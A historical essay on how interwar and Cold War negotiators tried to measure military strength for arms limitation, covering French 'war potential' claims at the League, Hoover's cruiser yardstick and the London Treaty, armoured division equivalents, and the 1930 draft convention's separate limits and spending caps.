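1. In a long war, the side that can raise more men and make more weapons has the advantage, whatever the two sides had at the start.
2. States differ greatly in this capacity, and cuts in peacetime forces leave the difference untouched.
3. Equal peacetime forces therefore favour the state with more people and industry.
4. A fair scale must make up for that, either by allowing the state with less potential a larger peacetime army or by guaranteeing it help.

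The first premise rested on the experience of 1914–18, and the Assembly had already accepted it in substance. To support the second, French officials pointed in 1925 to Germany's larger population and much larger steel and chemical industries. They concluded that cutting "visible" armaments would leave France in an inferior position.

A hypothetical example shows why a cut could have that effect. Suppose two neighbouring states each have a standing army of 400,000. In the first year of a war, the smaller state can raise another million men and the larger two million. Ignoring losses, they have 1.4 million and 2.4 million after a year, so the smaller state has 58% of its neighbour's strength. If a treaty cuts both standing armies to 100,000, the two are still equal on the first day of a war, but after a year they have 1.1 million and 2.1 million, and the smaller state is down to 52%. Deeper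 cuts bring the ratio closer to the ratio of potential, which here is 50%.

To get back to 58%, the smaller state would need a standing army of 225,000 against its neighbour's 100,000. The fourth step requires this, which makes the argument hard to accept. A state that outnumbers its neighbour by more than two to one on the first day may only want to survive a long war, but it could also start a short one and win. The neighbour cannot tell which it intends. The first premise also no longer supports the argument if the war ends in six weeks, because steel that a factory would have made in the second year makes no difference.

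### What a treaty can limit and what it can count

Viscount Cecil, who had drafted the treaty of mutual defence, spoke for Britain on the Preparatory Commission. *The League and Disarmament*, a September 1926 editorial on Papers Past, reports that he told the French that no procedure of international law could limit a country's economic and industrial resources. He gave the House of Lords the same answer in June 1926, according to Hansard. He said that a country's war strength depended in the end on its population and resources, which no agreement could reduce, but that a treaty could reduce the army that stood ready to attack.

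The commission had already agreed with him in May. It found that limiting ultimate war strength was not practicable at the time, but that states could limit the forces they kept permanently in peacetime or could use without mobilising first.

This was less of a defeat for France than it looked. According to Chirouf, the Supreme Council of National Defence had accepted that nobody could limit population, natural resources or industrial development. It made an exception only for aircraft and chemical factories, which a state could quickly convert to war production. With Germany in mind, it suggested an international watchdog to stop any one country from monopolising them.

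The French claim that survived was that potential should count when the League decided how large a peacetime army each state could have. Lord Parmoor, who had opened the debate in the Lords, could not see how the commission could use peacetime strength as its basis and still consider potential. The two are compatible if potential helps to set the limit and the limit applies only to peacetime forces, much as a golf handicap takes account of a player's talent without limiting it.

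Cecil understood this and told the Lords that nobody still proposed to reduce ultimate war strength. He fairly restated the French point that a surprise attack probably could not overwhelm a strong nation but might overwhelm a weak one, then dismissed it as "semi-metaphysical". His other arguments were better. Any inquiry into potential would have to cover all of a nation's resources, moral as well as material, and he was reluctant to start one. He also predicted that when governments fixed the actual numbers, the most important question would be how well armed the country next door was.

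His emphasis on forces ready to attack answers the third French premise more directly. A state needs time to turn its potential into an army. If no state has a force that can invade without preparation, a country with little industry gets months of warning, in which other states can come to its aid. In the invented example, the larger neighbour's extra million men would arrive too late to stop that aid.

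That reply works only if the other states do come. Article 16 of the Covenant obliged League members to act together against an aggressor, but delegates at Geneva were still asking what the obligation meant, and French planners did not trust it. Their 1926 guidelines described the guarantees available to France after Locarno as "not yet precise, nor quite complete", and made obtaining more of them the French delegates' main aim in the arms talks. So the two sides disagreed less about the importance of industry than about whether help would arrive in time, which a better measure of steel production would not have settled.

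### What the experts reported

The French won the first vote on the issue. Papers Past's *Disarmament No Nearer*, a cable of May 1926, reported that the French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, had secured a majority for basing limits on each nation's potential power to arm. Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy voted with him. The correspondent thought Italy did so because it opposed any control of armaments and expected the plan to hinder it. He was plainly hostile to the French, so his account of Italy's motive is uncertain, but a government that wanted no agreement had reason to favour the longest list of factors.

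The commission divided the technical work between two sub-committees, one of army, navy and air experts and one for economic questions. In October, the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) cited a cable saying that the commission had endorsed the French view that limits must take account of manpower and industrial resources. Britain and the United States contested it. A month later, the New Zealand Times' *Many Difficulties* (1926) added that people were the most important factor in war, both as soldiers and as makers of war products, and that the most important products were food, steel, money, fuel, nitrates, sulphuric acid and rubber.

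The findings were awkward for France on two points. The experts confirmed the French fear that a state could quickly turn its dye works into poison-gas plants, but they also said it was impossible to restrict the manufacture of gases that industry used. The chemical watchdog could therefore do little. And if people were the most important factor, the League would have to decide what to do about the millions of men trained through conscription, and France had a great many of them.

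Listing the factors that made up a country's potential was not enough to measure it. There is no fixed rate for converting steel into nitrates, and a country short of one may not be able to use its surplus of the other. The value of each factor also depends on the rest. Growing no rubber is a serious problem for a state that an enemy fleet can blockade, but a minor one for a state whose own fleet controls the sea routes. Scoring rubber, geography and sea power separately and then weighing them against each other would miss this dependence.

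### The trained reservists

Esher had left trained reservists out of his units, though they are an element of war potential that is relatively easy to count, because governments know how many men they have called up and trained. By the logic of the French argument, reservists should have been among the first elements included in the scale, but France spent years keeping them out.

Paul-Boncour gave the commission three reasons. The large reserves resulted from the war and would shrink over fifteen to seventeen years as the men aged. Reservists were hard to supervise, unlike soldiers in barracks. And a limit on weapons would restrain reservists anyway, since they could do little without equipment.

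Chirouf finds none of these convincing. Conscription would keep producing reservists after the wartime ones grew old. A treaty could limit their number by capping how many men each state called up every year, but France rejected this method. It was also odd to hold that inspectors could count guns but not men. He thinks the real reason was that French defence depended on conscription, which provided about five million trained men. A French delegate came close to admitting this when he told the commission that the principles of French national defence allowed no concession on reserves.

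The reservists dropped out of the calculation through two naval bargains. In 1928 Britain agreed to leave them out, and in return France accepted limits on certain categories of warship instead of a single limit on total tonnage. In 1929 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, also gave way. The Spectator explained that he still held his view but saw a chance of quick agreement on naval questions and wanted to be free to pursue it.

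Countries outside these bargains resented them. A New Zealand official report, also in Papers Past, describes a League Assembly at which the Hungarian and Austrian delegates protested that the commission had left out both trained reservists and stocks of war material. The Swedish delegate said that the great powers' compromises amounted to an agreement to "limit the limitation and reduce the reduction of armaments".

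By then the questionnaire had lost its importance. Britain and France had each submitted a draft treaty in March 1927, and Gibson told Washington in *The Chief of the American Representation on the Preparatory Commission (Gibson)* that such drafts would replace the original agenda as the basis for work. The commission's eventual text, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), limited average daily effectives, the number of men actually serving on an average day.

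### China's six factors

The search for a scale began again when the World Disarmament Conference met in 1932. In March officials compiled the delegations' proposals in the League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932). The Chinese delegation wanted six factors to determine each country's armaments on land, at sea and in the air:

- the size of its territory
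- its population
- the length and nature of its land frontier and coastline
- the ease of its communications by land, sea and air
- its degree of security against attack from outside
- its national resources

This is close to the list of 1925, with territory added and the time needed to mobilise left out. In the table it has no weights, and no indication of whether ample resources should raise or lower a country's allowance. Other delegations proposed quite different starting points:

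| Delegation | Proposed basis for each state's limit |
|---|---|
| Persia | Its geographical situation and special conditions |
| United States | A fixed number of men for internal order, plus a relative number for defence |
| Turkey | The same maximum for every state, within ten years |
| Soviet Union | Existing forces, with the forces of allies added together and milder cuts for the weakest |
| Germany, Austria, Hungary | The limits in the peace treaties, as a model for everyone |

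The American proposal is the most careful attempt to save part of the checklist. It separated policing, which a state needs whatever its neighbours do, from defence, which depends on them. Nobody had to compare railways with birth rates to decide how many men a state needed for policing, so the dispute narrowed, but the size of the defence contingent remained as open as before.

An example shows how much the missing weights mattered. Three invented states, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are to share 300,000 soldiers. A panel scores each state from 1 to 10 on three factors from the Chinese list, with a higher score meaning a stronger claim to a large army.

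| State | People and territory to protect | Exposed frontiers | Scarce resources | Score at 60/20/20 | Score at 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Birch | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Cedar | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

The first weighting gives 60% to people and territory, because an army exists to protect them and a large country needs more protection. The second gives 40% each to exposed frontiers and scarce resources, because a country is in danger when invaders can reach it easily and it can't rearm in time. Both are reasonable, but they rank the three states in opposite orders. If the panel divides the soldiers in proportion to the scores, switching from the first weighting to the second cuts Alder's allocation from about 122,000 to 77,000 and raises Cedar's from about 81,000 to 124,000.

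The order can change even if the panel chooses moderate weights. If the other two factors share the remaining weight equally, Alder ranks above Cedar when people and territory count for more than about 42%, and below it when they count for less. A general is unlikely to be persuaded that the right figure is 45% rather than 40%.

Whether a factor counts for or against a state can matter even more than its weight. Suppose Cedar's delegate persuades the panel that a large population and territory are war potential, in the French sense, and should count against a state. The panel then subtracts the scores in the first column from 10, so Alder's 9 becomes a 1 and Cedar's 2 becomes an 8. With the weights still at 60/20/20 and the facts about Alder unchanged, Alder's army falls from 122,000 to 36,000.

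### A bad measure or biased judges?

Most governments argued for the factors that suited them. France wanted the scale to count Germany's potential but not France's own reservists. According to The Spectator (1927), France also defended submarines and destroyers as the natural weapons of a weak navy guarding its shores, and Britain replied that it was bound to have large ships. Germany, whose army was already at the treaty limit, wanted everyone else to accept that limit as a model. China, which had a vast territory and population, proposed counting both.

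Chirouf makes the most serious charge of this kind, arguing that French soldiers and experts designed their principles to protect the country's forces from any disarmament. The guidelines he quotes support much of this, though they also show a real fear of Germany. French officers were also right that industry matters in a long war, even if saying so served their interests.

Even five impartial judges would have had to choose between weightings of 60/20/20 and 20/40/40, and only a war could have tested their choice. They could have settled it by a vote, but the resulting scale would have recorded their decision without measuring anything, and every government would have had to trust five strangers with the size of its army. The list was therefore an inadequate measure whoever used it. This made self-interest harder to check, because nobody could prove that a government had chosen the wrong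 factors.

The commission's procedure also let each government open with the factors that helped its case. The commission accepted a French proposal that each country should begin by announcing the largest limitation it could accept and its reasons, and that the conference would then judge whether to ask for more.

Smaller groups of states did better. In 1923 five Central American republics agreed on ceilings for their armies. The ceilings, which Chirouf lists, ranged from 2,000 men for Costa Rica to 5,200 for Guatemala. Cecil cited Latin America to the Lords as proof that the problem was soluble. But these were a few neighbours with small forces. Their success shows that states can agree on unequal ceilings through bargaining, but it isn't evidence that anyone had found a formula for setting them.

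Such a bargain is easier when most of the parties are like Birch, which gets 96,000 soldiers under one weighting and 99,000 under the other, and so has little reason to fight over the choice. France and Germany were more like Alder and Cedar. If the League counted potential, Germany would face a much larger French army for as long as the treaty lasted. If it did not, France would have to rely on guarantees that its planners did not trust.

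## Weighted scores: the naval yardstick and later force comparisons

The League's checklist had no weights, so each government could supply its own, whereas a weighted index fixes them in advance. The United States proposed such an index for cruisers in 1929, after a conference had failed because the two largest navies wanted different kinds of ship.

### The cruiser quarrel of 1927

Delegates from Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva in June 1927 to extend the Washington limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) follows the talks from the American side. The Americans proposed a single class of cruisers, with up to 300,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and up to 180,000 for Japan. They wanted to use most of their share for treaty cruisers, the 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. The British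 wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, about 600,000 tons in total, divided into two classes with a strict limit on the larger ships.

Geography explains much of the difference. Britain had long shipping routes to patrol and bases along them, so it needed many cruisers and could accept a short range. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted ships that could travel far without refuelling. The General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the US Secretary of the Navy, feared that two classes would force the country to build small ships it had no use for. The Board also complained that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers, which would not count towards any tonnage limit.

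Time reported that the British and Americans were still deadlocked after agreeing on a compromise total of 450,000 tons as a basis. That total could mean 45 ships of 10,000 tons or 75 ships of 6,000, and the British would not let the Americans put their whole share into large ships. Japan wanted a much lower total than Britain did, which would have been a problem even if the other two had agreed.

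Cecil, now a British delegate, became so abusive towards the American admiral Hilary Jones that Gibson, the chief American delegate, threatened to leave. The British also revealed that they had measured their battleships in the Admiralty's own "legend" tons. Under the treaty definition, their fleet came to about 604,000 tons, which made the ratio agreed at Washington closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3. The conference broke up on 4 August. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, including 23 that were to carry 8-inch guns.

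### Hoover's yardstick

That same month Jones suggested a solution to the State Department. A formula could express the value of a cruiser with 6-inch guns as a fraction of a standard ship, the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. With suitable fractions, the American programme and the existing British cruisers might both fit under the 300,000-ton limit the Americans had proposed in 1927. So from the start the aim was to find weights that suited two known fleets.

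Gibson put the idea to the League's Preparatory Commission in April 1929. Time called it the "Hoover Formula", after the new American president, Herbert Hoover, and reported that Gibson was ready to share the details in confidence with any government that asked. Neither Britain nor Japan asked, and the commission adjourned without debating the idea.

A change of government in London revived the plan. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador, Dawes (1929), forwarded a letter of 8 July from the new prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald. MacDonald accepted parity with the United States, measured by an agreed "yardstick" that would allow for the two countries' different needs. He wanted an officer from each navy to work it out and expected little trouble in applying it. Ten days later, in another letter Dawes forwarded, MacDonald wrote that only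 the yardstick was missing from a complete agreement.

Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, was more careful in his reply, recorded in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). He thought that sending for officers immediately might set the navy departments against each other, so he asked the two governments to agree on principles first. The yardstick would take account of displacement, guns and age, and their weights might differ by type of ship. He did not expect it to be a "mathematical nicety".

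Stimson left out speed, protection and living quarters because he considered them "entirely relative to the other factors". He presumably meant that a designer limited to 10,000 tons can add armour only by giving up something else, such as speed or guns. This is true, but one designer may choose better trade-offs than another, and the yardstick would give both ships the same score.

In late July Stimson added more detail in another State Department telegram. The new 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns would be the standard, cruisers would be due for scrapping at 20 years, and the two sides would compare their fleets as they would stand in 1936. Only two technical questions remained, he wrote, namely how much to deduct for age and how much for smaller guns. The proposal amounts to this:

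score = displacement × age factor × gun factor

An invented example shows how much those two deductions mattered. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns scores 10,000. A ten-year-old, 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns has an age factor of 0.7 and a gun factor of 0.8, so it scores 7,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 3,920. Ten of the large ships therefore equal about 25 of the small ones. If the experts decide that a 6-inch gun is as good as an 8-inch gun, the gun factor rises to 1.0, the small ship scores 4,900, and about 20 of them equal the ten large ships. A navy with ten large cruisers would lead a rival with 23 small ones under the first gun factor and trail it under the second, without any change to either fleet.

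### What the US Navy's experts worked out

When Hoover asked for specific values, Jones valued the 6-inch gun at 0.96 of the 8-inch. Crews loaded the smaller gun by hand and could fire it faster, so it delivered the same weight of shell, and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. In the invented example, his factor would make ten large ships equal to about 21 small ones. He also estimated that a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life retained 60% of its original value, and that most of the decline came late.

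The General Board put the final value at 50%. The difference hardly mattered for a fleet of new ships, but a 20-year-old cruiser would score a sixth lower with the Board's figure than with Jones's. The Board still considered tonnage by category the most dependable measure, and ranked a formula of tonnage, age and gun calibre as the least desirable. It said the age and gun factors were subjective because the result depended on the values someone chose for them.

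The proposals of September 1929 confirm the Board's view. *Naval Armament*, a press report from that month, gives Britain's final requirement as 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, 15 of them with 8-inch guns. The Americans proposed 21 cruisers with 8-inch guns and 15 with 6-inch guns, totalling 315,000 tons. Britain's 15 ships with 8-inch guns came to about 147,000 tons, and the 21 American ones to about 210,000. The table shows both fleets' scores at three possible gun factors, with no adjustment for the ships' age.

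| Value of a 6-inch ship, ton for ton | British score | American score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (Jones) | 331,000 | 311,000 |
| 0.72 | 285,000 | 286,000 |
| 0.60 | 262,000 | 273,000 |

With Jones's factor, Britain is ahead by about 20,000 points. At a factor of 0.72 the fleets are level, and below that the United States leads. Age factors would change all of these totals. An expert could therefore choose a pair of factors to support calling the American proposal either parity or a surrender.

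Other people were also choosing weights to fit a result. *Reduction of Sea Power*, a press cable sent in August 1929 after a meeting between Hoover and his naval advisers, reported that the two sides would probably reconcile their views by giving a low value to cruisers meant mainly for policing the seas. Britain could then keep its patrol ships because they would hardly count. By January 1930, a newspaper article called *The American Fleet* was using the yardstick to argue that the United States was already well ahead. It counted guns and found that the United States led by 45 in the heavier calibres.

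Jones and the Board never gave the British the values in their formulas. Withholding them made sense as a bargaining tactic, because the British could have used a generous figure for the 6-inch gun against them. But it meant that the two governments never had a common measure, though both had accepted the yardstick in public.

If the two governments had written fixed values into a treaty, each navy would also have looked for the type of ship that the formula undervalued, much as the Washington limits had led them to build cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons. Suppose the treaty sets the gun factor at 0.8 and gives each navy 300,000 points. A navy that builds only new ships with 6-inch guns gets 375,000 tons. If Jones was right that those ships are worth 0.96, its fleet has the strength of 360,000 tons of large cruisers, 20% more than a rival that built the standard ship.

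### Eighteen large cruisers or twenty-one

By September the dispute had narrowed to three ships. MacDonald would allow the Americans 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and the General Board wanted 21. On 11 September Hoover summoned the Board to the White House, and its members told him that MacDonald's latest offer proved the British had abandoned the yardstick. Hoover and Stimson denied it. Stimson later recalled that Jones himself at one point dismissed the yardstick as camouflage. The Board returned to its rooms without giving way, and three officials, including Stimson, followed it there during the day. After eight that evening the Board agreed to accept Britain's 339,000 tons but still insisted on 21 large cruisers.

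A State Department telegram a few days later lists three options for the three ships: 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, about four smaller ships in their place, or 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns. The third option came from MacDonald. Under Jones's factor of 0.96, the United States would have lost 4% of the three ships' 30,000 tons, or 1,200 tons in a fleet of 315,000. The Board rejected the option, saying there was no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on so large a hull. Either the Board did not believe Jones's factor, or it wanted something from the 8-inch gun that the formula did not measure.

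MacDonald stopped at 18 because he expected that if the Americans got more, Japan would raise its own demand to a level that Australia, New Zealand and Britain could not accept. That concern did not depend on how British and American cruisers compared. The formula could at best balance two navies, and the American officers seem to have given little thought to Japan's.

The disagreement was very small by the standards of 1927. According to the Evening Post's *America and Britain* (1929), Dawes told a dinner of journalists in November that the two countries differed by 30,000 tons of cruisers out of a total of 2,400,000 (a little over 1%).

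The yardstick was only partly responsible for closing the gap. Most of the gap closed because the British lowered their demand from at least 70 cruisers to 50, which was a real reduction and not a new way of scoring the same ships. In a letter that Dawes cabled to Washington, Gibson wrote that the essential change was one of attitude. MacDonald was acting on the belief that the two navies would never fight each other, so he had no need to balance them exactly. In 1927 the British had flatly refused to let the Americans have more large cruisers. Now MacDonald and his navy minister said they did not mind how many more the Americans had, though Dawes rightly predicted that they would modify this position.

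The formula did help the two governments begin. It let MacDonald announce parity in July 1929, before anyone knew what parity would mean in ships, and it gave each government a way to defend unequal tonnages at home. Braisted concludes that it brought the two sides back to negotiation and eventually to agreement. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* is harsher. It says that no yardstick was forthcoming and that concentrating on mathematics tended to obscure the political problem. Both are right, because the promise of a formula was useful in July, but by September the two governments were also arguing about the lack of an agreed one.

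### The London Treaty's two classes

When the five naval powers met in London in January 1930, the American delegation prepared to accept 18 large cruisers. In exchange for giving up three, the United States would have 70,000 tons of new cruisers with 6-inch guns instead of 35,000. It was trading 30,000 tons of large cruisers for 35,000 tons of small ones, which implies a gun factor of about 0.86. By Jones's factor, 31,250 tons of small cruisers would have been equivalent to the large ones given up.

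Jones still fought the plan. He told the delegation that the United States could not match British bases and merchant shipping, and so needed cruisers "of long range and greater power of survival", although his formula scored neither range nor survival. A younger officer, Captain Van Keuren, criticized the survivability of the large cruiser, which the yardstick used as its standard and gave full marks. He called it an artificial type whose designers had sacrificed protection for speed and heavier guns.

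When Stimson remarked on the futility of the yardstick, Jones answered that it had only ever been meant for specific programmes at a particular time. The delegation kept to 18. The treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, divided cruisers at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and gave each class its own total. In thousands of tons, rounded, the limits were:

| | Large cruisers | Tonnage | Smaller cruisers, tonnage | All cruisers |
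|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180 | 144 | 324 |
| Britain | 15 | 147 | 192 | 339 |
| Japan | 12 | 108 | 100 | 209 |

This was close in form to what Britain had asked for in 1927, two classes with a strict limit on the larger ships, but it gave the United States a lead in those ships that Britain had refused at the time. During the talks, The Spectator described a bargain in which Britain gave way on the strongest cruisers and the United States on total tonnage.

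Because large and smaller cruisers had separate totals, the negotiators did not have to agree on how many tons of one class equalled a ton of the other, as a yardstick would have required. Each government still made that calculation privately when it decided whether to sign, but they could use different rates. An American admiral could believe that 33,000 extra tons of large cruisers were worth more than Britain's 48,000 extra tons of smaller ones, his British counterpart could believe the opposite, and both could recommend the treaty without accepting the other's rate.

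Separate totals also made it easier to reach agreement with Japan, whose negotiators had wanted 70% of American strength since 1921. The treaty gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage in large cruisers and 70% in smaller ones, so neither government had to accept or refuse 70% in every category. An American senator and a Japanese delegate settled these terms in private, apparently without consulting the naval staff.

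Few admirals recommended the treaty. Every member of the General Board testified against it in the Senate, as did Jones, and opposition in the Japanese navy was strong. Jones's colleague Admiral Pratt supported it, partly because he doubted that Congress would pay for a larger fleet by 1936 anyway.

### Armoured division equivalents

Cold War planners returned to weighted scores when they compared the armies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, because separate counts gave too many different answers. CIA (1976) contains what seems to be a Soviet staff article, which describes two hypothetical groupings with the ratios below.

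| What planners count | First side : second side |
|---|---|
| Divisions | 1 : 1.1 |
| Tanks | 2 : 1 |
| Mortars | 2 : 1 |
| Artillery over 100 mm | 1 : 3 |
| Artillery under 100 mm | 1.5 : 1 |
| Anti-tank guided missiles | 1 : 2.4 |
| Nuclear delivery systems | 1 : 1.3 |
| Personnel | 1 : 1.2 |

The first side is ahead on three counts and behind on five. According to the article, nobody can tell which side is stronger without further calculation, and planners must also allow for differences in quality between weapons of the same kind.

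The US Army's method did both. Analysts gave each weapon an effectiveness index, which compared its firepower, mobility and survivability with those of a standard weapon of its type. They also gave each type a weight, so that a tank could count for more than a mortar. For each division, they multiplied the number of each weapon by its index and its type's weight, added up the results, and divided by the total for a standard US armoured division. This gave the division's score in armoured division equivalents (ADEs).

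In a simplified, invented example, the standard division has 300 tanks and 100 guns, all with an index of 1. Tanks have a weight of 60 and guns a weight of 40, so the division scores 300 × 60 + 100 × 40 = 22,000. A rival division has 320 tanks with an index of 0.8 and 60 guns with an index of 1. It scores 320 × 0.8 × 60 + 60 × 40 = 17,760, or 0.81 ADE. The rival has more tanks than the standard division but scores about a fifth lower.

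The score improved on counting divisions, which made the Warsaw Pact look stronger than it was because American divisions were larger than Soviet ones. It also reflected new equipment, which a plain count of tanks would not show.

But Soviet planners had their own formula, which gave different results. CIA (1977) applied both formulas to the same divisions. The Soviet formula uses a motorised rifle division with older tanks as its unit of measurement.

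| Division | American formula | Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| US armoured | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| US mechanised | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Soviet tank | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| Soviet motorised rifle | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A Soviet tank division had 64% of the strength of a US armoured division by the American formula and 82% by the Soviet formula. If 50 Soviet tank divisions faced 35 US armoured divisions, the American formula would give 32 against 35, a small American lead. The Soviet formula, on its own scale, would give 50.5 against about 43, a Soviet lead of 17%. If the two governments had tried to write a treaty that gave them equal scores, they would have repeated the argument of 1929, but over dozens of weapons instead of two sizes of gun.

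### Counting forces and modelling battles

Even with a perfect score for every division, planners could not have predicted who would win. Several American scholars argued about this in the journal *International Security* in the 1980s. John Mearsheimer claimed in 1982 that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in central Europe. He relied partly on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, and partly on NATO's ability to hold the few routes suited to a fast armoured advance.

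A hypothetical example shows why he considered the overall ratio insufficient. The attacker has 12 equal divisions and the defender has 10, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The defender puts one division in each of the front's eight sectors and keeps two in reserve. If the attacker puts one division in each of seven sectors and five in the eighth, it outnumbers the defender 5 to 1 there. If both reserve divisions arrive in time, the ratio falls to 5 to 3, well below the rule's threshold. The total scores are the same in both cases, so the result depends on roads, intelligence and how quickly the defender's commanders react.

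Barry Posen and Joshua Epstein tried to include such things in models of the fighting. Posen estimated how fast each side would lose forces as an attack widened the front, and varied assumptions such as the effect of air power. He also argued that NATO spent more than the Warsaw Pact on command, supply and repair, which a count of weapons leaves out. Epstein rejected the three-to-one rule. In his model, the attacker slows down and the defender withdraws when their losses get too heavy. Both thought NATO's prospects were better than the usual counts suggested.

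Eliot Cohen replied in 1988 that all three were too optimistic. He objected to how they had chosen their data and thought they had neglected things that are hard to model, such as surprise, Soviet military methods and the politics of an alliance under attack. Mearsheimer defended the three-to-one rule against Epstein the following year, but no war tested the competing assessments.

The models made disagreements easier to locate. Someone who doubted Posen's conclusion could change his figure for air power and see whether the result changed, which was impossible with a statement that the Warsaw Pact had more tanks. But most of the models started from weapon scores, so they still depended on the choice of weights. *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, used both a sample score for a combat division and a dynamic model of the fighting, and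 covered NATO's support forces in a separate appendix. Results were also sensitive to how quickly each side was assumed to mobilise and whether support troops were counted.

A planner could handle this by running the model many times with different values and looking for weaknesses that appeared in most runs. Treaty negotiators, however, need one set of values that a rival will also accept. In 1990, the two alliances agreed to separate limits on tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe.

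## Separate limits side by side: from the 1930 draft convention to modern treaties

Governments can sign a treaty with separate limits on tanks and aircraft even if they would never agree on how many tanks an aircraft is worth. In 1930, for example, Britain and the United States signed a treaty with separate limits for two classes of cruiser.

With separate limits, each government also knows the most it can face of each weapon. Suppose an index gives every country 1,000 points, and a tank counts as one point and an aircraft as five. A rival could have 1,000 tanks or 200 aircraft, and a cautious general has to prepare for either. If the treaty instead allows 500 tanks and 100 aircraft, the general has to prepare for no more than that. But separate limits are less flexible, because an island that has no use for tanks cannot exchange its 500 for more aircraft.

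### The draft convention of December 1930

The League's Preparatory Commission never found its scale of national circumstances, and it ended with separate limits. The League of Nations draft gave each arm its own metric:

| What the draft limited | Metric |
|---|---|
| Soldiers, sailors and airmen | Average daily effectives |
| Land weapons | Annual spending on buying, making and maintaining them |
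| Warships | Total tonnage, a division of that total by class, and annual spending on naval material |
| Aeroplanes | Number and total engine horsepower |
| Airships | Number, total horsepower and volume |
| All forces together | Total annual spending |

The commission left the figures to the World Disarmament Conference. The tables have empty rows for countries called A, B, C and D. The naval chapter contains numbers, but the commission took most of them from the Washington and London treaties as illustrations.

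To count its effectives, a government would add up the days of duty its men performed in a year and divide by the number of days in the year. A militia of 365,000 men who each train for 20 days performs 7.3 million days of duty, so it counts as 20,000 effectives, the same as a professional army of 20,000 men who serve all year. In its report, reprinted in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), the commission conceded that some armies could be considerably larger than their average and asked governments to explain their figures in a note.

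The peace treaty restricted Germany to long-service professional soldiers, and Germany objected that the draft had no method for turning conscripts and professionals into "comparable units of calculation". It was asking for a weight between the two kinds of soldier. Separate limits remove the need for weights between categories, but the items counted within each category still have to be weighted against each other. The draft weighted all soldiers equally, counting a day of any man's service the same as a day of any other's.

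The drafters partly addressed this by adding more limits. They set separate limits for officers and for men who had served longer than the longest conscript term in any signatory's army, so that no country could fill its whole total with veterans. They capped the length of conscript service, with an exception for countries where births had fallen. They also counted police, customs officers and forest guards whose training and weapons would let them fight without mobilisation.

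For navies, Britain had wanted a limit on each class of ship, while Italy wanted a single total that each government could divide as it liked. Under the compromise, a country would accept a total, declare how it meant to divide it, and then, after giving notice, move tonnage between classes up to a set amount. Small navies could move tonnage between surface ships freely. Any such transfer needs an exchange rate, and the draft set it at one ton for one ton. The Italian delegate clearly did not believe in that rate, since he was happy for countries to turn submarine tonnage into destroyers or small cruisers but said he would oppose transfers in the other direction.

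The draft convention also exempted some vessels. A warship of between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt only if it had no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedoes and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. Each of these figures was itself a threshold that someone would have had to check.

Aeroplanes had two limits because the delegations had proposed different metrics. With a limit of 100 aeroplanes and 40,000 horsepower, a country could have 100 machines of 400 horsepower or 40 of 1,000. A limit on numbers alone would have encouraged it to build the largest bombers it could, while a limit on horsepower alone would have let it build many small machines. But the delegations had not agreed on how to measure horsepower. The French suggested averaging an engine's output over two one-hour trials at a fixed air pressure and temperature. The British and Canadians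 thought no standard would work, and the Americans said that engines were changing too fast to choose one yet. Article 27 therefore says that horsepower "shall be measured according to the following rules" but does not list any.

The commission had the most trouble with land weapons. Germany proposed limiting the number of weapons of each type, as the draft did for aeroplanes, and the vote was tied at nine to nine, with seven abstentions. A proposal to limit both numbers and spending lost by eleven votes to nine, and a limit on spending alone passed by sixteen to three. The British delegation admitted that limiting numbers might be the best method in theory, but thought it impossible to make all countries accept enough inspection to enforce it. Governments already audited their budgets, and a limit on spending might also slow the development of new weapons, which a limit on numbers would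 not.

### Spending as a common unit

Spending seems to provide an index without a dispute over weights, because prices supply them. If a tank costs as much as four guns, a spending index counts one tank as equal to four guns, and military leaders don't have to agree on the ratio. The draft used spending as a measure for land weapons, for naval material and for all forces together, so the whole scheme depended on whether governments' spending could be compared.

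The League of Nations had faced this problem when its Assembly proposed a return to 1913 spending, calculated at pre-war prices. In 1923, the League's commission on arms reductions added to the objections already described. It said that 1913 was a year of "uneasiness, foreshadowing war", so using it as the base year would fix spending at the level of a continent preparing to fight. Some states had also taken on new duties since 1913, such as governing mandated territories. The Council postponed a decision.

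The same commission listed other bookkeeping differences besides pensions and colonies. Some budgets showed gross spending and others net. A navy that spends 100 million and earns 5 million by selling old ships reports 100 million gross or 95 million net. The functions of army and navy departments also varied by country, so one country's army or navy budget might include work that another country paid for under a different budget.

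Those differences matter less if a treaty compares each country only with its own past. A government that leaves pensions out of its military budget this year will probably leave them out next year, so the omission hardly affects the percentage change. A cap set at 90% of a country's own recent spending can therefore work with imperfect accounts, as long as the country keeps the same accounting method, but a cap that gives two countries equal spending cannot.

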